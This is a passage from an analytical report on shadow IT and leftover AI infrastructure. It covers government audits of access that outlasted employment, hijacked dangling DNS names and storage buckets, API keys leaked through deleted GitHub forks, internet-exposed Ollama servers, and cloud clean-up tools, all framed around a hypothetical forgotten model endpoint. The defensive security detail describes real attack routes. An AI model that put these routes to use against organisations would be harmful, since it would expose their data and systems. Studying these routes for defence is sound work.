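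All these figures depend on what people will admit. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 47 per cent of AI users said they had used it at work in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63 per cent had seen or heard of others doing so. Part of that gap exists because many people can notice the same colleague. *Underreporting of AI use* tried to measure underreporting by asking 338 university students about themselves and their peers. According to the University of Chicago's summary, about 60 per cent said they used AI, but they estimated that 90 per cent of their peers did. Other students, when shown this gap, mostly attributed it to shame and the fear of looking incompetent. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, since students may also exaggerate what their peers do.

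The bias may reverse in some workplaces. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that staff might overstate their AI use where employers want it, and Alex Imas, one of the researchers, agreed that context matters.

People's stated reasons are also open to doubt. Workers in *The Fabricated Front* (2026) could describe undisclosed AI use as efficiency instead of concealment, because the finished work looked the same. Participants in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) kept quiet because they feared that colleagues would judge them. Either reason can explain the same silence, and people tell interviewers whichever one is easier to give.

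A more basic problem with abandoned systems is that nobody can report a server they have forgotten. If a survey had asked Ruth in August whether she was running anything unapproved, she would have said no and believed it. Anonymity, which researchers use to encourage honesty, would not have changed her answer.

### Useful inventions and the security reply

Some researchers think shadow IT deserves more credit because employees know their own work, so what they build can show where official systems fall short. Klotz and colleagues found productivity gains in 33 per cent of the publications they reviewed and innovation in 25 per cent. One example was a web platform that employees at an engineering business built to handle drawings, orders and calculations.

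Silic, Silic and Oblakovic (2016), in *Influence of Shadow IT on Innovation in Organizations*, argue most directly that shadow IT is an important source of innovation. They studied a company of 1,500 people that openly encouraged shadow IT, interviewed 15 IT executives elsewhere and collected tweets from 65 chief information officers. However, their case study relies on interviews with two of the company's executives, who had reason to speak well of their own policy, and nobody counted the innovations or compared them with those of a stricter firm. More recently, Fortune (2025) described an MIT report in which staff at over 90 per cent of companies used personal AI tools for work, while only 40 per cent of companies had bought official subscriptions. According to the report, the unofficial tools often gave a better return than formal projects.

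The security reply is that the employee gets the benefit while the organisation carries a risk it can't see. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. It also cites IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which found that one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of shadow AI, and that organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. Shadow AI may not account for all of the extra cost, since a company that has lost track of its AI tools probably has other gaps in its oversight.

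Both sides have a point, but the case for shutting down leftover systems is generally stronger. A shadow system is most useful while someone is working with it, but its risk lasts as long as it runs and tends to grow as people leave. Klotz and colleagues note that such systems often depend on one or a few employees and lack documentation. Even a strong believer in employee innovation would have little reason to keep running a test that nobody has used for six months, since the company can keep the code and results after shutting down the server.

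### Amnesty, prohibition and faster approval

An amnesty lets staff declare unapproved systems without punishment. Whether they come forward depends partly on how they expect managers to react. *Shadow IT Use, Outcome Effects, and Subjective Performance Evaluation* (Allen, Burton and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on such reactions. In it, 526 business students played a regional director and set a bonus for a store manager. Some read that the manager had used the company's system, and others that he had built his own, against company policy. The average bonus was 14.29 per cent of salary with the official system and 13.22 per cent with the unapproved one, a difference of about $680 on his $64,000 salary.

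The researchers had expected good results to earn David credit for his initiative, but he received less for using his own system even when his store beat its profit target. The evidence for that comparison alone is weak. Profit mattered far more than the system, and beating the target added nearly five percentage points. The participants were students with an average age of 22, and real managers may be more lenient. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, one participant who sometimes has colleagues reporting to them had "turned a blind eye" to unapproved AI use several times.

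Allen and colleagues suggest that even a modest penalty gives staff a reason to hide their systems. If so, an amnesty that rules out disciplinary action but not lower bonuses or worse appraisals would offer weak protection. Offering staff something in return for disclosure may help. An expert in the Dutch university study described a policy of taking over researchers' storage devices and managing them, with backups and protection against ransomware. None of the studies here tested an amnesty, so it is unknown how many systems one would reveal. It would miss systems that staff have forgotten and would not reach people who have left.

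The evidence on bans is mixed. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 67 per cent of employees who used AI had broken rules in doing so where their employer banned generative AI, compared with 56 per cent where a policy guided its use and 33 per cent where there was no policy. The report suggests that outright bans may be ineffective. But a ban makes every use a breach, and the percentages leave out anyone a ban deterred from using AI. Suppose 60 of every 100 staff use AI under a guiding policy and 56 per cent of them, or about 34, break a rule. If a ban cut the number of users to 20, a rate of 67 per cent would mean only about 13 rule-breakers. The survey cannot show whether bans reduce use in this way, and only 6 per cent of employees reported a ban.

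Findings on punishment also conflict. *Understanding Shadow IT usage intention* found that sanctions had no influence on whether people intended to use shadow IT. *The Nexus Between Sanctions and Neutralization in Information Security* (2025), which surveyed 246 UK employees, found that strict sanctions could counteract people's excuses. But the UK survey covered removable devices and unsafe links, which people may find harder to excuse than a useful tool.

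Klotz and colleagues consider a complete ban on shadow IT unreasonable in general but accept that strict prohibition may suit critical processes and highly regulated businesses. For an AI developer, this suggests a narrow ban, such as a rule against copying model weights to unmanaged storage, which protects something valuable and is easy to understand. Banning all unofficial experiments would prohibit a lot of harmless work and give staff more to hide.

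Faster approval would remove one common excuse. TechIntelPro reports a survey of 2,000 UK and US employees in which 63 per cent thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if no approved option existed. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) identifies the sponsor as BlackFog, which sells security software. Faster approval won't help if the approved tool is poor, however. In the Cybernews poll, according to the Journal of Accountancy, 52 per cent of employees had approved AI tools but only 33 per cent said these fully met their needs. Ruth had approval from the start but no enforced end date.

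### AI researchers compared with office staff

AI researchers can do far more than the typical respondent in these studies. An office worker who wants an unapproved system usually signs up for an outside service, but a researcher can build one in an afternoon. Researchers also have legitimate access to GPUs, cloud accounts and models, so they may have less need to go outside the official systems and more opportunity to misuse them unnoticed, since an unapproved job on an approved cluster looks much like any other job. Competition between developers probably also tightens deadlines, although none of these studies measured that.

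Habit, reluctance to ask and the example of colleagues seem likely to be motives at AI developers too, since they don't depend on the software involved. The survey percentages, such as the 59 per cent of American workers who use an unapproved AI tool, are no guide to how many researchers run an unlisted endpoint, which takes more effort, costs the company money and usually appears on a bill.

The larger gap is that nearly all this research concerns why people start using a system, while a leftover exists because nobody shut it down. Klotz and colleagues do mention projects that miss their deadlines and continue unofficially because the staff involved don't want to admit it. At an AI developer, this might be a training experiment that has used up its allotted GPU time and continues under another project's quota. Its owner would know about it and have a motive to keep quiet, so an amnesty might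 persuade them to disclose it. To find a system like Ruth's, the company would do better to show each team a list of the machines it is paying for and ask what each one is doing.

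## Audits of access that outlasts employment

The obvious time to ask employees what they are running is when they leave or change teams, because they can still answer and someone has to review their access anyway. US inspectors general (independent auditors attached to federal agencies) have repeatedly checked whether access ended when people left. Their published counts cover open accounts and permissions, but not the jobs or servers that former employees had left running.

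### The offboarding chain

Offboarding depends on word of the departure reaching several people and systems. The manager reports it, the personnel system records it and the IT department closes the login. Somebody then has to deal with whatever the login does not control, such as access tokens, keys, service accounts and running machines.

*USCIS Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2022), from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, examines how the US immigration service, USCIS, ends departing staff's access. Staff should give their manager two weeks' notice, and the manager has to tell a clearance officer. The officer files a ticket with the date access should end, and the IT service desk closes the login, ideally within 24 hours of the person leaving. The auditors sampled 297 people who left in fiscal year 2021. Of these, 98 still had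 network access after 24 hours, and 48 of those 98 kept it for at least 22 days.

In 83 of the 98 cases, the failure happened at the first step, with the service desk receiving no notice or one that was late or incorrect. When the notice was correct and timely, the desk generally closed the account on time, so a faster service desk would have helped in at most 15 cases.

Automatic closure has the same weakness if a person has to trigger it. At Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the access system closes an account on the holder's leaving date if someone has created a departure record. Bureaucracy Times' *Hundreds of Separated CBP Contractors Still Have System Access, OIG Finds* (2026), a blog post about the audit, reports that 1,208 of the 8,013 contractors who left had accounts that closed late. For 623 of those, nobody created the departure record until more than 30 days after the contractor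 had left.

Personnel records can also be wrong for months without leaving many accounts open. *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024), by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), examined contractors at the US tax service (IRS). In April 2023 the personnel system listed 18,454 contractor staff as active, but 1,821 of them no longer had a current contract. The auditors found that only 15 of the 1,821 had live network access that October, though they could not check another 299 because the IRS could not find their identification numbers. Something other than the personnel system had presumably closed most of the accounts.

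TIGTA (2025) found 279 IRS users who were listed as departed in the access system and had lost their network access, but still had permission to use at least one sensitive system. The IRS pointed out that removing network access reduces the risk, and most of these users would indeed have had no way to reach the system. But anyone who found another route in could still have used their permissions.

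Closing a login also has little effect on work that has already started, because the login controls who can begin a session. On a typical Linux cluster, a running process keeps the user ID it started with and continues until it finishes or something stops it. A token that a program obtained by signing in often works until it expires. A service account's key is a separate credential, so anyone who has the file can sign in as that account, even after the employee who created it leaves. A nightly task that runs under the employee's own name may well fail once the login closes, but the same task will continue if it runs under a service account.

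Official checklists for departing staff rarely cover servers that those staff started. The IRS process for departing contractors, as TIGTA outlines it, covers badges, laptops and software accounts but has no step for such servers.

### Leavers whose logins stayed open

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did worse than USCIS on a stricter test. According to Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE's access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds*, 159 of the 190 departed staff whom auditors checked still had access after their last workday. An ICE script should have disabled any account unused for 45 days, yet 25 accounts were still open at least 45 days after the person left. The auditors' explanation, according to HSToday's *OIG Finds Weaknesses in ICE's IT and Network Access Controls*, was that supervisors and system administrators had not followed the procedure correctly.

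DHS OIG's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2023) reported that 75 per cent of the leavers' accounts auditors examined at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) stayed active after the last workday. HSToday puts the number of such accounts at 263, which implies that auditors examined about 350. Managers were supposed to schedule each closure in advance but often relied on backup controls, which are triggered by events such as a change in pay status or an identity card going inactive. Those controls eventually closed 214 of the 263 accounts.

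Backup controls like these limit the damage, but payroll data arrives late, and an inactivity rule misses the accounts most worth finding, which are those that a program or an intruder is still using.

### Staff who stop work before they leave

Some people finish work weeks or months before they formally leave. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, had 153 such employees in 2018. MeriTalk reports that more than 44 per cent of them kept computer access, physical access or both for too long. TVA had no way to tell its security teams that someone on the payroll had stopped working. The inspector general counted six departures on "less than friendly" terms and 33 due to job cuts.

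The IRS had the same problem on a far larger scale in 2025, when thousands of its staff accepted an offer to resign later in the year and stay on paid leave until then. In June, about 17,000 of the nearly 21,500 employees on this leave still had network access, and more than 14,000 could use at least one sensitive system. They were all still employees, so comparing accounts with the payroll would not have flagged any of them.

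MeriTalk describes a later audit of 52 former IRS employees who had used their own phones or tablets for work. The IRS had failed to remove network access from those devices for 23 of them, all of whom had taken deferred resignation. Auditors raised the problem on 1 October 2025, and the IRS removed the access the next day. It also produced evidence that none of the 23 had used the network after leaving, which shows that these audits measure opportunities for misuse rather than actual misuse.

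A researcher at an AI developer could be in the same position during a notice period, a sabbatical or a long parental leave. The personnel system would still list them as a current employee, so any compute job in their name would appear to have an owner even though nobody was looking after it.

### Comparing the rates

| Agency | Group that auditors checked | Access open too long | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
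| USCIS, 2021 | 297 leavers | 98 (33%) | 24 hours |
| ICE | 190 leavers | 159 (84%) | Last workday |
| FEMA | About 350 leavers | 263 (75%) | Last workday |
| CBP, 2023–24 | 365 employees who left | 72 (20%) | Prompt closure; policy allows 3 days |
| CBP, 2023–24 | 8,013 contractors who left | 1,208 (15%) | The same |
| TVA, 2018 | 153 staff who stopped work early | Over 44% | Timely removal after work stopped |
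| IRS, June 2025 | Nearly 21,500 staff on paid leave | About 17,000 (79%) | None; still employed |

An average of these percentages would have no clear meaning. An account closed the morning after someone's last day would count as a failure at ICE but a success at USCIS. Some groups are samples and others are whole populations. The combined rate for all seven rows is about 61 per cent, but it falls to 20 per cent without the IRS row.

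Longer delays give a fairer comparison between ICE and USCIS. At USCIS, 16 per cent of the sampled leavers kept access for at least 22 days, and at ICE, 13 per cent kept it for at least 45 days. The large gap between the headline rates therefore comes mostly from accounts that closed within a few days or weeks. Long delays matter more for forgotten systems, because closing a login two days late gives a thief a little extra time but hardly affects whether a server is still running a year later.

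Wilkinson (2026), in *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds*, covers the fifth such audit within Homeland Security, of the Transportation Security Administration. The auditors found that this agency also did not consistently disable the accounts of people who had left, and they blamed staff shortages and lack of time as well as inadequate policies. All five agencies therefore had the same problem, which is more informative than any single rate. They may not be typical, since auditors tend to choose agencies where they expect problems.

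Fixes have been slow. When DHS OIG (2024) summarised its first three audits that January, 24 of its recommendations were still open, according to HSToday. ICE had planned to carry out its seven by July 2024, but the official page for DHS OIG's *ICE Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* lists four as open, including those on departing staff, transfers and service accounts.

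Physical credentials have similar problems. The Intercept (2022) reported that Homeland Security missed its 18-hour target for nearly half of the identity cards it should have deactivated, and that more than 36,000 of them may never have been deactivated.

### Internal transfers

Transfers are harder to handle than exits because the login has to stay open and someone has to decide which permissions belonged to the old job. The new manager may not know what those permissions were for.

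When employees changed offices, USCIS left it to the new manager to review their access. In fiscal year 2021, 864 people changed offices there without any formal check on their access. The personnel office produced a report every two weeks naming everyone who had moved, but did not use it to see whether managers had done the review. An internal security review had identified the gap in May 2017, and USCIS had still not closed it in August 2022.

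FEMA could not show that it had removed old permissions for any of the 2,797 people who changed offices between October 2020 and January 2022. ICE had no process for tracking which permissions should change. Neither case establishes how often people kept access they no longer needed, since some may have lost their old access or still needed it.

In the CBP audit, 615 of the 3,697 employees who transferred (17 per cent) kept access they no longer needed, and 531 of those came from the agency's most sensitive offices. CBP's software removed old permissions only on the transfer date, because a later removal might have taken away permissions that the employee had just received for the new job. If a manager entered the transfer a day late, the old access could therefore stay indefinitely. The precaution was reasonable, and an AI developer could plausibly make the same choice to avoid interrupting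 a researcher's work.

Removing access on time can make the problem of leftover systems worse if nobody takes over the resources, as happened with Ruth's endpoint. An auditor would still count her transfer as a success. A sensible transfer process would name a new owner for each resource before removing the permission.

### Service accounts and old passwords

The best public figures on service accounts come from the same USCIS audit. Auditors tested 112 of these accounts to see whether anyone had confirmed in the past year that they were still necessary. Nobody had done so for 84 of them, or three-quarters, and eight had gone more than five years without a check. This happened because USCIS' access system could prompt managers to review ordinary accounts but not service accounts, and nobody had set up a manual alternative.

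USCIS had not changed the passwords on 653 service accounts for over a year, despite a rule requiring annual changes, and 338 of those passwords were more than five years old. Anyone who learned one of the 338 and left within the past five years would still know a working password, even after their own login was closed. They would usually also need a way onto the network to use it.

People could also hide their identity by signing in directly as a service account. USCIS prohibits this, but 738 service accounts allowed it. Sixty-one users could also reset the password of one highly privileged account because they had inherited the permission by mistake, without anyone realising.

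CBP made the same mistake on a far larger scale. FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* reports that all of CBP's network users, more than 76,000 people, could use a highly privileged service account and could have changed passwords or security settings. *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) adds that the agency's access management system did not cover every application, so CBP had a limited view of its service accounts. CBP has since revoked the excessive privileges.

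These figures don't include the number of service accounts that had outlived their purpose. Without a review, the agency cannot tell whether an account runs something essential or whether an engineer who has since left set it up for a test. Switching off the wrong one could break a service that people depend on, so administrators have a good reason to leave unfamiliar accounts alone, and the accounts accumulate.

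### Misuse of leftover access

A US state government organisation learned that documents describing its computers and users had appeared on a dark-web brokerage site. *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee*, a 2024 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and a partner organisation, traces the documents to an intruder who signed in with a former administrator's account, which the organisation had not disabled promptly. The password had probably leaked in an unrelated breach.

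That account gave access to two virtual servers: a document-sharing server that the former employee had managed and a virtual copy of that person's old workstation. The intruder probably took a second administrator's password from the document server, where it was stored. That administrator's account had administrative rights on both the organisation's own network and its cloud, and neither account had multi-factor authentication. CISA found no sign that the intruder had gone on to the cloud, where the sensitive systems were.

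The organisation disabled the first account and took both servers offline only after the alert. The servers had stayed up after the person associated with them left, and at least one of them made the intrusion worse. It is unclear whether the servers were in an inventory or whether a colleague had taken them over.

CISA also warns about a default setting in Microsoft's cloud directory that makes anyone who creates a new tenant its top administrator. If that person leaves without appointing another administrator, the tenant may have no current employee in charge. This could easily happen with an old test tenant like the one at Microsoft.

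A former Cisco engineer directly caused more visible damage. He resigned in about April 2018 and got into the company's systems at Amazon Web Services on 24 September, according to *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco's Network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. He then used his own Google Cloud account to run code that deleted 456 virtual machines behind Cisco's video-meeting service. More than 16,000 customer accounts went down for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded customers over $1 million. He admitted that he had acted recklessly.

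ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* notes that he had worked on automation for the platform team, which gave him access to those servers. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement which credential still worked five months after he resigned. A rule like ICE's would have closed an unused personal login well before then, but it might not have covered a key or a shared service account. At an AI developer, the same kind of access could let a former employee copy or delete model weights.

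### How far the audits apply to AI developers

No comparable audit of an AI developer seems to be public. The large developers are younger than these agencies and have far more engineers to build automation, so they probably close most logins faster. Many technology companies connect the personnel system to a single sign-on service, so that recording a departure once closes dozens of accounts. CBP had a similar connection, but it failed whenever a manager entered the departure late, and busy managers at AI developers may also enter departures late.

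The later links are a greater concern. AI research relies on automated pipelines for training, testing and copying data, and each may have its own service account and keys. USCIS had neglected its service accounts even though they mostly did routine administrative work. A research cluster will have many accounts that someone created for one experiment, and the person who knows what they do may have since changed teams.

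The chain can fail whenever someone leaves or changes teams. There seems to be no good public figure for how many people do so at AI developers each year, so these audit rates cannot be converted into a number of exposed accounts. If CBP's rate of 17 per cent applied to the roughly 150 engineers whom Anthropic reassigned during its 2026 security drive, about 25 of them would have kept access they no longer needed. The real number may have been much lower, because Anthropic was cutting back standing access at the same time. Engineers on a temporary assignment might also have had good reason to keep their old permissions.

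Divisions between departments can keep monitoring staff from learning about entire systems, as well as individual accounts. The IRS moved its equipment-tracking system to the cloud in November 2024, but the staff who collected audit logs told TIGTA they did not know the system existed. An engineer's private test server would have been even less likely to come to their attention than this official system, which was in daily use.

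When someone leaves, an AI developer worried about leaks has to weigh cutting off their access quickly against letting them help find and shut down what they were running. US government guidance calls for access to end as quickly as possible after an unfriendly departure, and FDIC OIG's *The FDIC's Incident Detection and Response Program* (2026) told the federal bank insurer to update its policies because staff who leave involuntarily pose a higher risk. Cutting off a researcher within minutes of a resignation makes a repeat of the Cisco case less likely, but the researcher can then no longer look up or shut down what they were running, and may not want to help. Their old team has to rely on existing records linking them to machines, keys and copies of models.

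## Scans and inventories of forgotten environments

When machines can't be found through records, someone has to search for them directly. Outside researchers scan the public internet for machines that respond, while owners search their own accounts. Most published scans come from security companies, which sell products to address the problems they count.

### Names that outlive their cloud resources

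A website or storage folder in the cloud often has two names. An engineer chooses one, such as "acme-demo", when creating it at the provider. The other is an address on the company's own domain. An entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, directs visitors from that address to "acme-demo". When the project ends, the engineer deletes the resource to stop the charges, and the provider makes the name "acme-demo" available again. If nobody removes the DNS entry, the company's address still points to that name. Any other customer of the provider can then register "acme-demo" and control what visitors to the company's address see, without breaking into anything.

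Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, watched for such takeovers from 2020 to 2023. They began with about 1.5 million internet names that pointed to cloud resources, mostly belonging to governments, universities and large companies, and were monitoring 3.1 million by the end. They found 20,904 hijacks across 12 cloud platforms. Hijacks were hard to tell from ordinary redesigns, since hijacked pages often had valid security certificates. The researchers looked for groups of sites that changed in similar ways at about the same time, read the new pages, and turned what they found into signatures for a wider search.

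Some hijacks ended within 15 days, but a third lasted more than 65 days, and some lasted over a year, according to a summary that one of the researchers wrote for APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Hijackers had taken over names at 31 per cent of the Fortune 500. Three-quarters of the abuse was done to raise the search rankings of other websites, mainly gambling and adult sites, so the hijackers were interested in companies' reputations with search engines much more than in their secrets.

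The hijacks amount to about 0.7 per cent of the names the researchers were monitoring at the end. The share of names left pointing at nothing must have been higher, because a name counted only once somebody had claimed it and put up content that the researchers recognised as malicious. Earlier researchers had tried to count unclaimed names too, and one group found more than 700,000 domains pointing to unused cloud addresses. But those were numerical addresses, which providers hand out at random from a large pool, and Frieß and colleagues found no case in which a hijacker had gone to the trouble of obtaining one. They also showed how much a count depends on the test for whether a site is live. In their own data 89 per cent of hijacked sites answered a web request but only 72 per cent answered a ping, so a scanner relying on pings would declare many working sites dead. (One of the researchers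 works for IONIX, a security company.)

Abandoned storage has the same weakness, but the visitors are often programs. For research published in February 2025, the security company watchTowr took control of about 150 abandoned storage buckets at Amazon Web Services. According to CyberScoop's *Here’s all the ways an abandoned cloud instance can cause security issues*, the buckets received more than 8 million requests in two months, from banks, military networks and NASA among others. Some requests were for software updates or complete virtual machines, which the requesting programs would presumably have run. One bucket was linked to a popular open-source compiler, and watchTowr guessed that an attacker could have claimed it at any point in about nine years. Amazon replied that customers had deleted buckets while other people's applications still referred to them. That is a fair description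 of the cause, but the people running those applications had no way of knowing the buckets had been deleted.

WatchTowr picked its buckets because they were abandoned, so its work gives no abandonment rate, but Eye Security's does. Sonneveld (2026), in *How abandoned cloud storage becomes an attack vector*, reports that the company checked more than 15,000 Azure storage names that websites and programs still referred to, and found that anyone could register 621 of them, or about 4 per cent. Eye Security registered all 621. About half began receiving traffic immediately, and one had nearly 10,000 downloads a day of scripts that can run commands on Windows machines. The article ends with a sales pitch and gives the most space to the most alarming cases, but the count is simple and another researcher could repeat it.

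These leftovers are references to machines that no longer exist, whereas Ruth's endpoint was a running machine with stale records. A developer could easily create such leftovers by deleting a forgotten resource. Suppose Ruth's old team finds her storage folder and deletes it, but a colleague's evaluation script still downloads the checkpoint from that folder every week. If the provider lets a stranger register the folder's name, the stranger can supply a different model, or a file that runs code when the script loads it. The team should therefore search its code for the name before deleting the folder.

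### Keys in deleted and personal forks

The best count specific to AI companies is of leaked credentials. In 2025 the security company Wiz searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for keys and passwords belonging to companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* reports verified leaks at 65 per cent of them. SecurityWeek specifies that this is 65 per cent of the listed companies with a presence on GitHub, or around 30 companies.

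Many of the keys were in places that ordinary scanners skip. Git, the system underneath GitHub, keeps every earlier version of a file, so deleting a key from the current version leaves it in the history. Deleting a fork, which is a copy of a repository under another account, may not remove a key either, because GitHub stores a public repository and its forks together. Anyone who has the identifier of a change saved to the fork may still be able to reach that change through the original repository. An engineer might fork a company repository, paste in a key to get a test working, and delete the fork that evening, believing the key is gone too. The only reliable remedy is to cancel the key with the service that issued it.

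Wiz also searched the personal repositories of people connected with each company. It started from the public list of members, added followers, contributors and people with matching accounts on other sites, then checked which of them belonged to the company. One company with only 14 members on GitHub had leaked a secret even though it had no public repositories, so scanning its own public code would not have found the leak.

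In the most serious case that Wiz describes, an access token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company it does not name. Other keys exposed the training data for many private models. The first case involved a leaked token rather than a shadow deployment, but the token was in a copy of code that its owner probably thought was gone.

The 65 per cent figure counts a company with one leaked key the same as one with a hundred, and a company with more staff has more chances to appear on the list. The figure also doesn't measure how many forgotten forks exist, since most forks contain no key. Wiz has an interest in a high number because it sells tools for finding such leaks, and Google Cloud now has a page for its products, *Secure everything you build and run with Wiz*. But Wiz also reported that it could not confirm its initial hypothesis that every AI company with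 a large enough presence on GitHub would have leaked something. It found no leaks at one company with 60 public repositories and 28 members.

Almost half of Wiz's warnings about the leaks failed to reach the company or got no reply, which is at least as worrying as the leaks themselves. A developer can fail to act on even an exact report of a forgotten credential if the report goes to an inbox that nobody reads.

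### Exposed model servers

Ollama is a free program for running AI models on one's own hardware, and it has no built-in password. On a normal installation, only programs on the same machine can reach it, but a common way of installing it opens it to the network, and many tutorials include a step that does the same by hand. If no firewall blocks access, anyone on the internet can use, copy or delete the models.

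In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for Ollama servers every day for the year ending in February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses that responded at least once, but only 16,059 responded on the last day. About a quarter of all the addresses appeared on only one day, half on five days or fewer, and a tenth on at least 90.

The number of exposed servers reported depends heavily on how long the scan ran. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (2026), a joint project with the scanning company Censys, reports 175,108 hosts over 293 days, while Censys's *Ollama Drama* reports about 21,100 for one day. Both companies sell security services, and the larger number attracts more attention, but the daily count is closer to what an attacker would find at any given time. Some hosts that seem to disappear quickly have probably just changed address, since home broadband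 providers often assign customers new ones and a scanner counts the same machine again under each.

Most of these servers do not belong to AI developers. SentinelLABS placed 56 per cent of the hosts on telecom networks of the kind that serve homes and offices, and the most common models were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which anybody can download. Xu and colleagues found that cloud and hosting companies dominated, but they gave more weight to addresses that stayed visible for longer, which favours rented servers because they are more likely than home computers to be on all day. Neither team tried to identify machines run by AI developers, and SentinelLABS could not classify between 16 and 19 per cent of hosts by type of network. These totals cannot sensibly be used to estimate the number of unlisted endpoints at a company like Ruth's.

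The scans offer some evidence of how people treat a model server after setting it up. Xu and colleagues looked at addresses running versions of Ollama with any of five known security flaws. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43 to 2.90 per cent of these addresses ever moved to a fixed version. The population became somewhat safer mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. The scan would have missed any owners who upgraded and changed address at the same time, but the rates are so low that most of these servers were probably never upgraded.

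Ruth's endpoint would have appeared in such a scan only if it used Ollama's usual port and accepted connections from the whole internet. Even then, the address would have belonged to Google Cloud, with nothing to connect it to her employer. AI developers have good reason to keep internal models on private networks, where no outside scan can reach them, so a clean result is weak evidence about the systems that matter most.

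### Microsoft's clean-up

An owner can see behind its own firewall and knows which accounts it pays for. The largest published clean-up is Microsoft's. The Stack's *Microsoft CISO Igor Tsyganskiy* connects it to the intrusion through the company's old test tenant. The figures come from progress reports on Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) to the latest, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026).

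| Progress report | Unused tenants removed | Unused applications removed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2024 | 5.75 million | 730,000 |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | 550,000 more, making 6.3 million | Not listed here |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | 560,000 more | 83,000 more |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | Not listed here | 1.4 million |

Microsoft had about 228,000 employees in mid-2024, so 5.75 million tenants would be about 25 per employee. Software probably created a large share of them, for instance automated tests that opened a new tenant on each run and never closed it. If so, the total reflects a few careless scripts more than the habits of individual staff. An AI developer whose agents can open cloud accounts could build up a similar backlog much faster than its headcount would suggest.

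The later rows are more informative because they show what Microsoft found after a thorough search. In September 2024, Microsoft said it had completed a full review of the applications in all its production and productivity tenants. If the 1.4 million in the latest report is a running total, Microsoft has removed nearly as many unused applications since that review as during it. It also removed more than half a million tenants in each of the next two reporting periods. One clean-up was not enough, perhaps because more applications and tenants fell out of use afterwards, or because Microsoft widened its search or tightened its definition of "unused".

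Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* similarly describes clearing out unused tenants as difficult and stopping them from returning unnoticed as harder. The 2024 report mentions a new system that creates test tenants with secure settings and a strictly enforced lifetime, the control that Ruth's two-week test lacked.

These numbers don't measure how many environments Microsoft had lost track of. Microsoft had to know a tenant existed before deleting it, so the table counts neglected systems, some of which may have been on an inventory all along. Microsoft also gives no starting total with these figures, so readers can't work out what share was removed, and a large number removed looks like progress however many remain. It is also reporting on itself, in documents that recommend its security products to customers.

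### How Google flags an abandoned project

Google Cloud groups a customer's machines, storage and accounts into projects. In 2021 it introduced a tool for finding forgotten projects. Melnyk and Inamov (2021), in *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender*, explain that Google had the same problem and tested a prototype on its own projects first. Forgotten projects were hard to identify because some projects are inactive on purpose. For example, a project might exist only to hold a login token that another system needs.

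According to Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender*, the tool currently starts by collecting signs of use from the last 30 days, such as network traffic, running machines, storage requests, billable services and service accounts that have logged in. Customers can extend this window to up to a year. If an organisation has more than 50 projects, the tool ranks them against each other and treats roughly the least active tenth as low-use. It applies fixed limits to smaller organisations instead, including fewer than 100 calls a day to Google's APIs.

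The tool then checks logins and ownership. It recommends deleting a low-use project if nobody has used any of its OAuth tokens, a common kind of temporary login credential, for 180 days. It recommends finding a new owner for a busy project if every assigned owner has left the company or has done nothing in the project for 90 days. The tool bases each recommendation's priority on the worst security problem in the project. A top priority probably means the project contains a storage folder open to the public.

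A person decides whether to delete the project. If they do, everything in it shuts down immediately, but Google waits 30 days before erasing it. During that time, anyone who turns out to need the project can have it restored, although some data may be lost. Microsoft recommends a similar routine for unused applications: check whether the application is obsolete or needed only at certain times of year, disable it reversibly, wait 15 days, and then delete it permanently. The waiting period gives people time to notice a mistake, but it is too short for something used once a year, so the reviewer has to identify such uses beforehand.

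The sports retailer Decathlon deleted 775 projects after trying Google's tool, and its cloud security officer said that no one complained, which suggests that few of them were in active use. However, this account comes from a customer quotation in a product launch, and it doesn't cover abandoned projects that the tool failed to flag.

The ranking rule makes such failures likely. If a company has 1,000 projects, 300 of them abandoned, and the tool treats the bottom tenth as low-use, it can recommend at most 100 for deletion in the first round. The other 200 have to wait until those are deleted. If only 20 projects were abandoned, someone would still want at least 80 of the 100 low-use projects, though the token check should rule out some of these. The number of recommendations is therefore a poor estimate of the number of forgotten projects.

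Ruth's endpoint would be hard for the tool to catch. Her project has a large server running all day and a service account that logs in every night, so it would probably rank well above the bottom tenth and never come up for deletion. The search for missing owners looks more promising, but it covers only projects with assigned owners who are all inactive. When Ruth changed teams in June, the company removed her access to the old team's projects. If she was the only owner, the project may have had no assigned owner left for the tool to check, so removing her access could have hidden it from this search. Neither rule would have helped if she had put the endpoint in a busy project that her team still used, because the tool assesses each project as a whole.

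### Accounts that no inventory covers

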